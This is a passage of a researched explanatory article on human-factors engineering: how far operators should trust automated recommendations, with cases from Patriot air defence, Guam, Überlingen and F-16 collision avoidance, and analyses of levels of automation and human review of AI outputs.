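# How far operators should trust a machine's recommendations, and how to set and test the right balance

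## What trust in a machine's recommendation means and how it goes wrong

Human-systems integration is the engineering practice of treating people, their training and their equipment as parts of one system. It took its modern form in 1986, when the US Army set up a programme to account for soldiers' needs and limits in the design of new equipment. The US Navy and Air Force had started related programmes in 1977 and 1982, and several allied governments later modelled theirs on the Army's. Practitioners work out how many people a control room needs, what those people must know, what their screens should show and which tasks a machine should take over.

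A recommendation is a machine output that proposes a judgement or an action to a person, such as a suggested diagnosis, the classification of a radar track or an alarm. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and decides whether to act on it. Operators can lose the benefit of an excellent detector by ignoring it or cause harm by obeying a poor one, so engineers concerned with the whole system need to understand why operators follow or reject recommendations. Trust is a large part of the reason, because operators seldom have time to check a complicated machine for themselves.

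### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The standard definition of trust comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which describes it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable to it. Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually performs for a given kind of case and condition. Reliance is what the operator does, which may be following a recommendation or leaving the matter entirely to the machine.

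Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See separated these meanings with a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They defined trust as an attitude. If trust instead meant following the machine, a researcher would record distrust when an operator ignored the machine because of overwork.

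An operator can trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A pilot who fully trusts the autopilot may still fly a short turn by hand because programming it would take longer.

An operator can rely on a machine without trusting it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that it can make sense to rely on an AI system that does a task worse than a person would, if doing so frees the person for something more important. For example, a control-room operator with a low opinion of an automatic level controller may still leave a tank to it while dealing with a fire in the next building.

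Reliance on a machine also depends on self-confidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic model in which people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves, and are more likely to rely on it when their trust is greater. Under that model, a novice and an expert could trust a machine equally but use it quite differently. Better knowledge of a machine does not necessarily change behaviour either. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but barely affected their willingness to take its advice.

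Calibrated trust is trust that matches the machine's trustworthiness. Appropriate reliance means following recommendations when that is the better choice and not otherwise. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that human factors research ultimately aims for appropriate reliance, and that calibrated trust matters as a way to achieve it. The literature does not distinguish the two clearly enough. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers measure calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the machine's recommendations, though these measures have problems of their own.

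### What trust rests on, and how well it can fit

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that operators can base their trust on. Suppose a hospital ward has an alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

- **Performance** is what the automation does, now and in the past. A nurse who has seen the alarm come before most of the real cases on her ward trusts it on this basis.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. The nurse may know that the alarm depends heavily on heart rate, and so discount it for a patient whose drugs slow the heart.
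- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended. If they built it for adults and the hospital has just installed it on a children's ward, the nurse has a reason for doubt before it has made a single mistake there.

Trust can be volatile when it rests on only one thing, whether that is the machine's record, its method or its purpose. A nurse who knows only an alarm's record cannot tell whether one bad night was due to chance, a limit of the method or the alarm being on the wrong ward. Lee and See use this to explain why operators' trust sometimes survives a failure and sometimes collapses.

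They then distinguish three ways in which trust can match, or fail to match, what the machine can do. *Calibration* is the match between the level of trust and the machine's capability. If a machine is right seven times in ten, an operator who expects it to be right nine times in ten overtrusts it, and one who expects five in ten distrusts it. *Resolution* is how much trust changes as capability changes. It is poor if, for example, the machine's accuracy rises from 60 per cent on blurred images to 98 per cent on sharp ones, but the operator's confidence rises only from 80 to 85 per cent.

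*Specificity* is how much an operator's trust depends on the particular part of the machine or the particular time. A pilot whose trust has high functional specificity may trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to fly an approach. A radiographer whose trust has high temporal specificity becomes warier the morning the hospital changes its scanner, rather than waiting for the yearly figures.

Calibration gets most of the attention, but it is of little use on its own. A machine might be right in 80 per cent of cases overall because it is always right on easy cases and hardly ever right on hard ones. An operator who has 80 per cent confidence in every recommendation would then have perfectly calibrated trust on average, but would not know which recommendations to refuse.

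The National Academies committee reached a similar view from experiments, which have conflicting results and show that calibrated trust alone does not guarantee that a person and a machine perform better together. One reason it cites is that calibrated trust makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases, because an operator who rightly doubts the machine has no better answer to use instead.

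The committee, which was writing about AI systems as members of military teams, also thought that most research treats trust too narrowly, as something that makes one person comply with one device at one moment. In an organisation, trust builds up over repeated dealings and spreads by reputation and gossip. Researchers also tend to assume that everyone shares a goal. A system that draws on wider information than the operator can see may recommend something that looks wrong to the operator, and lose trust without having performed badly. The committee wanted studies of how people and AI systems negotiate such conflicts, and of "directability", each one's ability to influence what the other does. It also suggested measuring distrust separately, because when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into two clusters, and differences in their predisposition to trust do not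 explain the split well. These are mostly proposals for research, and the committee presents many of them as its own judgement. It still adopts Lee and See's definition.

### Misuse and disuse

The usual names for the two ways trust goes wrong, *misuse* and *disuse*, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. For a single recommendation, over-reliance means following one the operator should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting one the operator should have followed. Parasuraman and Riley also described *abuse*, a failing of designers and managers who automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes whatever is left over. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

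They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often arise because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a danger is present in one case in ten thousand, and an alarm goes off wrongly in one safe case in a hundred, operators will hear about a hundred false alarms for every true one and will learn to ignore the alarm.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, when the operator follows bad advice, and errors of omission, when the operator misses a problem because the machine did not report it. Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that the operator assumes is working well. If the operator has lost skills through long reliance on the machine, the lapse can be harder to correct. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's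 advice even when the algorithm outperforms human judgement. It often develops after people see the algorithm make a mistake.

### Too much reliance: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system whose computer classifies what its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

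The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot battery's computer misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. They fired, but if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

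Trust was one of several causes of the shootdown. British investigators also blamed very broad criteria for what counted as an anti-radiation missile, a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, missing identification codes at the battery, and communications equipment that had not yet arrived from the United States. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). That finding clears the crew but leaves open whether the people who wrote the procedures were at fault.

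The F-18 was lost after commanders tried to be more cautious. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes what happened. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby so that batteries could stay in automatic mode without firing. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The director either did not know or forgot that in automatic mode this would release a shot. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker locked on to the F-18. The decision to rely on the machine had come earlier, with the choice of automatic mode, and nobody weighed and accepted a recommendation before the shot.

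Hawley names misuse as a major contributor to both shootdowns and traces it to the Gulf War of 1991, when apparent success against Iraqi missiles led the Army to trust the automatic mode far more than its original guidance allowed. That trust had some basis. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, found that in 2003 Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But those nine missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition flights, and the Board judged that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust its software, suited heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. In Lee and See's terms, the Army's trust lacked specificity, because the Army relied on a good record in one setting when it used the system in another.

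### Too little reliance: the silenced warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching Guam at night flew into a hill about three miles short of the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The island's radar facility had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which alerts a controller when an aircraft descends too low. It produced no alert because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had switched it off across nearly all of Guam's airspace.

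The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), from the American accident investigators, describes an intentional change to eliminate numerous nuisance alarms. In 1993, staff prepared software that limited warnings to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar. They reportedly meant it to be temporary, but it went into service in 1995, and new software kept the restriction in 1996. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) adds that FAA evaluators noticed the restriction in 1995, recorded it as information needing no action, and did not mention it at their next evaluation in 1997.

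A working warning system would have given the controller 64 seconds' warning, according to the FAA's *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468*. That was enough time to alert the crew and perhaps prevent the crash, though the controller had stopped monitoring the flight. The NTSB found that the probable cause was a tired captain flying the approach badly and his colleagues failing to challenge him, and it treated the silenced warning as a contributing factor. When the aircraft's own ground proximity system sounded a "sink rate" alert, the first officer replied "sink rate okay". The system had called out "minimums" three seconds earlier, and if the crew had begun to climb then, they would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet.

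It was reasonable for the FAA to put little trust in any single alert. Most of the alerts were a nuisance, and even after technicians retuned the system and restored it later that month, controllers still had about 18 false alarms a day. The FAA's mistake was to let its low trust in single alerts decide how it treated all of them, including the rare one on which a planeload of people depended.

### Why "trust it more" and "trust it less" do not help

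After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force in effect ordered everyone to trust the Patriot less. Batteries could fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to get it. By Hawley's account, the order took the Patriot out of the fight, and it did no harm only because, by luck, no more missiles came. Telling Guam's controllers to trust their alarms more would have worked no better, because they would have had to chase a stream of false ones.

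Telling an operator to trust a machine more fails for the same reason as telling her to trust it less. If she cannot tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones, each instruction reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose the machine makes a hundred recommendations, ninety right and ten wrong, and she follows eighty of them. On average, she follows eight wrong ones and rejects eighteen right ones. If she trusts the machine more and follows all hundred, she follows ten wrong ones and rejects no right ones. If she trusts it less and follows fifty, she follows five wrong ones and rejects forty-five right ones, on average. Whether either change is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and neither instruction includes that information.

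Better discrimination, the operator's ability to tell the machine's right recommendations from its wrong ones, would reduce both errors. Hawley argues that trust in such a system has to be specific to the situation, and that crews must learn from experience when they can leave it alone and when to look harder. Useful advice to the Patriot crew in Kuwait would have had to address their situation: a descending track, no identification reply, friendly aircraft returning home, and a minute in which waiting could reveal a false alarm or let a real missile hit them.

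## Dividing control over one action between a person and a machine

The Patriot's crew had more control over each shot in semi-automatic mode than in automatic mode. Through choices like this, designers and commanders determine much of how far operators will rely on a machine before it makes any recommendation. The usual terms for describing these choices originated in underwater engineering.

### Ten levels of automation

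Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They also drew up a ten-step scale of who decides and who acts. Later writers have reworded it slightly, and in its usual form it runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
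3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. It decides and acts alone, and the person has no say.

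The steps between levels are far from equal. Going from level 2 to level 3 only shortens the list of options, while going from level 5 to level 6 means the machine acts instead of waiting when the person does nothing. From level 7 upwards, the person can at best undo what the machine has already done.

The scale also covers choosing and acting much better than it covers the information behind them. A doctor who picks a treatment unaided is at level 1, even if a computer made the diagnosis and that diagnosis leaves only one sensible treatment.

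### Four stages of one action

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, calls this distinction "type", the part of the work that the automation supports, and "level", how the person and the machine divide control.

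Take a patient who is receiving morphine through a pump after surgery. Too much morphine can slow a patient's breathing until it stops, so someone or something must be ready to pause the pump. That means measuring the patient's breathing and blood oxygen, working out whether a bad reading comes from an overdose or from a sensor that has slipped off a finger, deciding whether to pause, and pausing. A hospital could divide the work in many ways, including these:

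| Design | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside monitor | Machine | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| Overdose alarm | Machine | Machine | Nurse | Nurse |
| Pause on consent | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, nurse approves | Machine |
| Pause unless vetoed | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless the nurse cancels within 15 seconds | Machine |
| Automatic pause | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, which then alerts the nurse |
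| Emergency button | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Machine pauses the pump and pages a doctor |

With the emergency button, the nurse does all the assessing and deciding, and the machine only carries out her decision. The overdose alarm formally leaves the choice with the nurse, but if she is at the other end of the ward and cannot see the readings, she has little information to base it on. The Patriot crew in Kuwait were in a similar position. They decided to fire, but the computer had already classified the target for them.

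The 2000 model includes a procedure for choosing among such designs. The designer first considers how each would affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, watchfulness and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

Moving a single stage of a task between person and machine can change how well people perform. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two automated versions of a flying task. In the partially automated version, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking error was significantly higher under manual control than in either automated version, but people responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The study therefore supports leaving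 weapon release to the pilot for performance reasons, apart from any moral or legal ones.

### Acting on consent and acting unless vetoed

Consent and veto give the same result if the operator always answers in time. If she doesn't answer because she is busy, out of the room or unsure, the action is stopped under consent but goes ahead under veto.

Suppose a machine proposes a hundred actions, ninety of them right, and the operator fails to answer twenty in time. If her failures to answer are unrelated to whether the machine is right, about eighteen of those twenty proposals are right and two are wrong. Requiring her consent would block the eighteen right actions along with the two wrong ones, whereas letting the machine act unless she vetoes would allow all twenty. Requiring consent is better only if a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as missing a right one. Wrongly pausing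 a morphine pump leaves a patient in pain for some minutes, but failing to pause it when necessary can kill, so requiring the nurse's consent is hard to defend. Requiring consent is easier to defend for a missile launch, where a wrong action could destroy an airliner.

In both settings, the operator can lose real control over the action. If she needs thirty seconds to understand a proposal but has only ten to veto it, the machine in effect acts alone and notifies her. If she approves forty proposals an hour without reading them, requiring her consent only delays the machine's actions.

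### Taking turns and controlling together

When an action lasts minutes or hours, a person and a machine can take turns controlling it, which is called *traded* control. For example, an airline pilot flies the take-off, hands over to the autopilot and takes the aircraft back for landing. The handover is risky because a person who has been doing something else must work out what is happening before she can act well. Designers often fix in advance which tasks the machine does and how far its control extends, and Taylor attributes much of automation's unexpected harm to this practice. Researchers on *adaptive automation* study machines that take on more work when the operator is overloaded and give it back when she is not.

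In *shared* control, the person and the machine act at the same time. In some robot-assisted knee replacements, the surgeon moves the saw while the robot's arm resists any movement outside the planned cut. Some cars nudge the steering wheel towards the middle of the lane with a force that the driver can feel and overpower. Because the driver is steering throughout, she never has to take over, and she can feel through the wheel which way the car is steering.

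Shared control works badly when the person and the machine act against each other and the person cannot tell why. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In each of two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a single faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to bring it back up. The crashes killed 346 people. The pilots could counter each push, but the system started again after they stopped trimming, and nobody had set a workable rule for whose command would prevail.

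### Roles for the users of AI agents

Software agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, take hundreds of small actions to fulfil one request. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) classify these agents by what the user does. They take one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, and give it a single request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

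- **Operator.** The user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when the user asks.
- **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The user might leave the reading to the agent and keep the data analysis, and can take over any part at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and works for long stretches, and asks the user which topics to explore. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over.
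- **Approver.** The agent comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that the user has marked for approval.
- **Observer.** The agent delivers a finished report. The user can watch a log of its activity, and has an emergency off-switch and no other control.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can make a very capable agent stop before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes expert work and the approver role for tasks with many low-stakes decisions, though they identify "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem with the approver role.

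The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is for sorting a company's own agents by risk, has already adopted the five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones. However, the same name can mean different things in different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several such scales, including one in which the AI is the "consultant" and waits for a person to call on it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the consultant is the person, whom the agent calls on when it needs to.

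Giving a whole agent a single level also hides the most important divisions of control. In the scheme's example, the approver-level agent needs the user's key to open an analysis tool but decides on its own which datasets to rely on. A user who cares about the conclusion might well prefer to choose the datasets and let the agent open the tool. An organisation that adopts the scheme would still need to list the consequential actions and decide how to divide control over each one.

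Their proposed test has a related weakness. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent passes a set standard. An agent could be rated at a low level either because its designers made it stop and ask or because it cannot do the job alone, and the scheme is meant to separate those two properties.

### Obeying the machine over the controller: the Überlingen rule

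Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When two aircraft are within roughly 15 to 35 seconds of a possible collision, their systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and one crew hears "climb" while the other hears "descend". The pilots fly the manoeuvres themselves, so this is level 4 on the ten-level scale, where the machine suggests one option.

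On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing with a crew of two were converging at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working two stations alone, noticed late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance system on the aircraft, TCAS, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing everyone on board.

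The controller could not see what TCAS was advising and repeated his instruction. German investigators found that the international and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had arisen the year before, when a Japan Airlines jumbo jet followed a controller's mistaken instruction against the advice of its TCAS and narrowly missed another of the airline's aircraft.

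In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the rules of the air, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS advisories.

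The plainest justification is that the crew has only a few seconds to start the manoeuvre, too few for a three-way conversation about who is right. TCAS also has better information for this narrow purpose, because its data update about once a second and include the direction assigned to the other aircraft, whereas a controller's radar picture can be several seconds old. Finally, ignoring a necessary advisory can lead to a collision, which is far worse than the few hundred feet of unplanned climb or descent that usually result from obeying a needless one.

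Coordination is a further reason for a fixed rule, and it would hold even if controllers were just as accurate as TCAS. The controller's instruction to the Tupolev would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS advice would have worked if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people, because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS. A pilot who weighs each advisory on its merits makes her aircraft harder for the other crew to predict, so a fixed rule can be safer than two crews separately using good judgement.

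The rule also shows a limit of the ten levels, which describe a system's design but not the operating rules that help determine who controls an action. TCAS only issues advisories, but a pilot who must follow them has hardly more discretion than one whose aircraft manoeuvres by itself. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the advisory, which removes the delay and the chance of a pilot flying it wrongly.

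### Taking control at the last moment: the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target, or unconscious after a hard turn has drained the blood from their brains. Warnings help some of them, but an unconscious pilot can't consent to a machine's action or veto it.

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and continually calculates the last moment an escape manoeuvre would still clear the ground. If the pilot hasn't acted by then, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It hands control back once the aircraft is clear, and the pilot can override it at any time. In 2016 a student pilot blacked out over Arizona, and the system pulled his jet out of a steep dive while his instructor shouted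 over the radio for him to recover. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive at the ground. A system that intervened five seconds earlier would often take control from a pilot who knew what she was doing, perhaps under fire, and pilots would switch it off. The F-16s would then have a working system but no protection from it, as happened with Guam's radar warning system in 1997.

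Waiting also gives the machine better information. When a diving aircraft is ten seconds from the ground, the pilot could be making an attack run or be unconscious, and the computer cannot distinguish the two. Almost every alert pilot would have pulled up before the last recoverable moment, so a pilot's failure to do so is strong evidence that she cannot pull up or has not noticed the danger. If the computer takes control wrongly at that point, it spoils a manoeuvre, but if it leaves control with her, she will usually die. This argument covers only terrain. The computer has no data on other aircraft or the pilot's mission, so its designers had good reason to make it return control promptly.

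*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons et al., 2016) found that test pilots' trust in the automatic system depended on almost no nuisance activations, an escape manoeuvre like one a pilot would fly, and training that showed the system was reliable. Ho and colleagues interviewed pilots in operational squadrons for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). In the first year, pilots generally received the system well and trusted it, and their trust grew over time.

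These studies measure attitudes, in a force whose pilots hear about every save the system makes. Trust also has an unusual role here, because the system acts on its own instead of giving recommendations for pilots to follow. Pilots can rely on it by leaving it switched on, as its designers intended, or by flying closer to the ground because it is there, which the designers did not want. Interviews are better at detecting the first kind of reliance.

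### Does more automation make failures worse?

Both aviation designs give the machine more control over one narrow action. Researchers have disagreed for over a decade about whether that is wise in general. They use the term *degree of automation*, which rises when a machine takes on a later stage of the work or a higher level within a stage. This ranking is only rough. For example, a system that fully automates diagnosis has no clear rank relative to one that merely suggests treatments, because diagnosis is automated at a higher level but treatment is a later stage.

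Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. Within each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation and by results, then measured how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale from +1 (always rising together) to −1 (always moving in opposite directions). With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions (+0.51) and their workload eased a little. However, they were less aware of the situation (−0.29) and performed worse when the automation broke down and they had to resume the task by hand (−0.34). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

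The trade-off was steepest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the figures were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though no more than three of the six seem to have measured performance after a failure. The proposed explanation is that people keep the situation fresh in mind when they make the choice themselves. The advice was to keep people involved in the choice wherever they may have to take over. The rankings recorded only whether differences were statistically significant, so a designer cannot use them to predict how much worse a failure will be.

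Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that 14 of the 18 experiments had used only students. The other four showed almost none of the pattern. Air traffic controllers, for instance, showed no effect on any measure. Practitioners also doubted that the levels were useful. An FAA working group found that several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their policies and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other features in ways that no single scale describes. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated drilling asked whether anybody present found the levels useful, nobody said yes.

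Wickens, who helped create the stages and levels of automation, had already defended them in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could answer some of the doubts about its use in design.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reported an experiment with eight crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. A computer helped the crews follow their procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest being none. While they worked, a pressure relief valve stuck open. With more automation, the crews handled the fault no worse and were more aware of the situation, but their workload did not fall.

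Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied that the wrong thing had failed. The valve stuck, but the procedure computer kept working, and a working aid ought to help people manage a broken valve. They also objected that:

- the awareness measure asked crews which readings were important, when it should have asked what the readings were;
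- the experiment had no measure of routine performance;
- eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference;
- the operators themselves reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased.

Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios to answer the complaint about numbers, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that researchers define failure in ways that do not fit real accidents. In the 737 MAX accidents, for example, MCAS worked as programmed but acted on a false reading.

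The objection about the valve is the strongest of these. Because of it, the nuclear experiment provides little evidence about crews whose aid breaks down or misleads them, the situation that most worries designers. The experiment does show that more automation need not dull experts when the aid works during a plant fault, a situation that control-room crews often face. Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from complex work remains ambiguous.

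Another realistic study, Balfe and colleagues' *Impact of Automation*, tested experienced railway signallers at three levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings. Workload fell as automation rose, even during disruption, and a middle level brought much of the benefit. Unlike the signallers, many people who now use generative AI have no training. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that the classic effects were found in trained people doing bounded tasks, and that nobody yet knows whether those effects weaken, persist or grow outside those conditions.

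Designers can reasonably treat the lumberjack effect as a hazard to test for, but they should be slow to assume it always occurs. The test must involve the people who will do the job, and the aid must fail during it, including by giving confident bad advice.

### Questions for the designer

The time before harm occurs should be compared with the time a slow but competent operator needs to notice, understand, decide and act. The average response time is not a safe basis for this comparison, because half of all responses may be slower. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), a review, cites a study in which the machine was the better choice for handling a failure when time was critical, and the person was better in most other cases.

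One consideration is who has the better information at that moment. The nurse at the bedside, unlike the nurse down the corridor, can see that the sensor has slipped off. Information that will arrive shortly also matters. With a few more seconds, the Patriot crew would probably have seen that what they took for a missile was an aircraft. The F-16's computer likewise needs a few more seconds to determine that the pilot is not going to pull up.

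Whether a machine should act before a person consents depends on whether anyone can undo the action or the effects of delaying it. A nurse can restart a paused pump within a minute of finding that the patient is well, so the machine can pause it first and report afterwards. Nobody can recall an interceptor that has hit an aircraft, so a person should consent before launch if there is time. The harm from a delay can also be irreversible, and a designer who considers only whether actions can be reversed will put a consent button in front of an urgent action.

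**What harm does each error do, and to whom?** The answer should determine what happens if the operator doesn't respond. It can differ between places that use the same machine. On a quiet ward, a false alarm may only mean a short walk for a nurse, but on a busy ward it may take the only nurse away from a patient who needs her.

Sometimes the answers conflict, as they did for the Patriot crew in Kuwait. Neither requiring the crew's consent to fire nor letting them veto it would have given them a good decision to make. The remaining option was to change the conditions around that decision, for instance by preventing the system from engaging that class of target where friendly aircraft were returning to land.

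## Deciding whether to combine a person with the machine at all

A designer who gives an operator a consent button or a veto assumes that the operator's judgement will improve the results. That assumption needs checking, because a capable person who reviews the recommendations of a more capable machine can easily make the results worse. The outcome depends mostly on what she does when she disagrees with a recommendation.

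### The break-even point for a reviewer

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, each of which either shows a fracture or does not. The machine classifies 900 correctly, and a doctor working alone classifies 800 correctly. Both are right about 740 of them, which fixes the other numbers:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 740 | 160 |
| **Machine wrong** | 60 | 40 |

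Each X-ray has only two possible answers, so the doctor and the machine disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens on 220 X-rays. The hospital now makes the doctor a reviewer, who sees the machine's answer and has the final say. When the two agree, she has no reason to change her answer, so 740 of those answers are right and 40 are wrong. Her value as a reviewer comes from the 220 disagreements. If she picks the right answer in a proportion *q* of them, she gets 740 + 220*q* X-rays right in total.

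The machine alone gets 900 X-rays right, so she beats it only if *q* is more than 160/220, or about 73 per cent. If she settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, she would get about 850 right. If she always chose correctly between the two answers, she would get 960, because she and the machine agree on the 40 X-rays that both get wrong.

If she always accepted the machine's answer, she would be right on 73 per cent of the 220 X-rays where only one of them is right. To do better, she must overrule it selectively. Suppose she overrules it on 48 of the 60 X-rays where only she is right, but also on 40 of the 160 where only the machine is right. She has caught four-fifths of the errors she could catch and kept three-quarters of the answers that only the machine got right, yet the total number of correct answers rises only from 900 to 908. If she wrongly overrules the machine 60 times instead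 of 40, the total falls to 888, and the hospital would do better without her review.

A better machine is harder for a reviewer to improve on. Suppose an upgrade brings the machine to 950 correct answers, while the doctor still gets 800 and both are right about 770. She is then right and the machine wrong on only 30 X-rays, while the machine is right and she is wrong on 180. To match the machine alone, she must side correctly in 86 per cent of their disagreements. A software update can therefore cause a reviewer who used to improve the results to make them worse, even though her own ability has not changed.

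The calculation gives all errors equal weight. It also assumes that seeing the machine's answer does not change what the doctor notices, though a mark on an X-ray might lead her to spot something or to stop looking. The calculation is still worth doing before anyone designs a review step. A hospital can fill in the table by having its doctors and the machine separately classify the same past cases, using cases where it knows the right answers.

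### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. The paper reports the differences in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

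On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (+0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). Adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 when people were better alone, but adding a person lowered it by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

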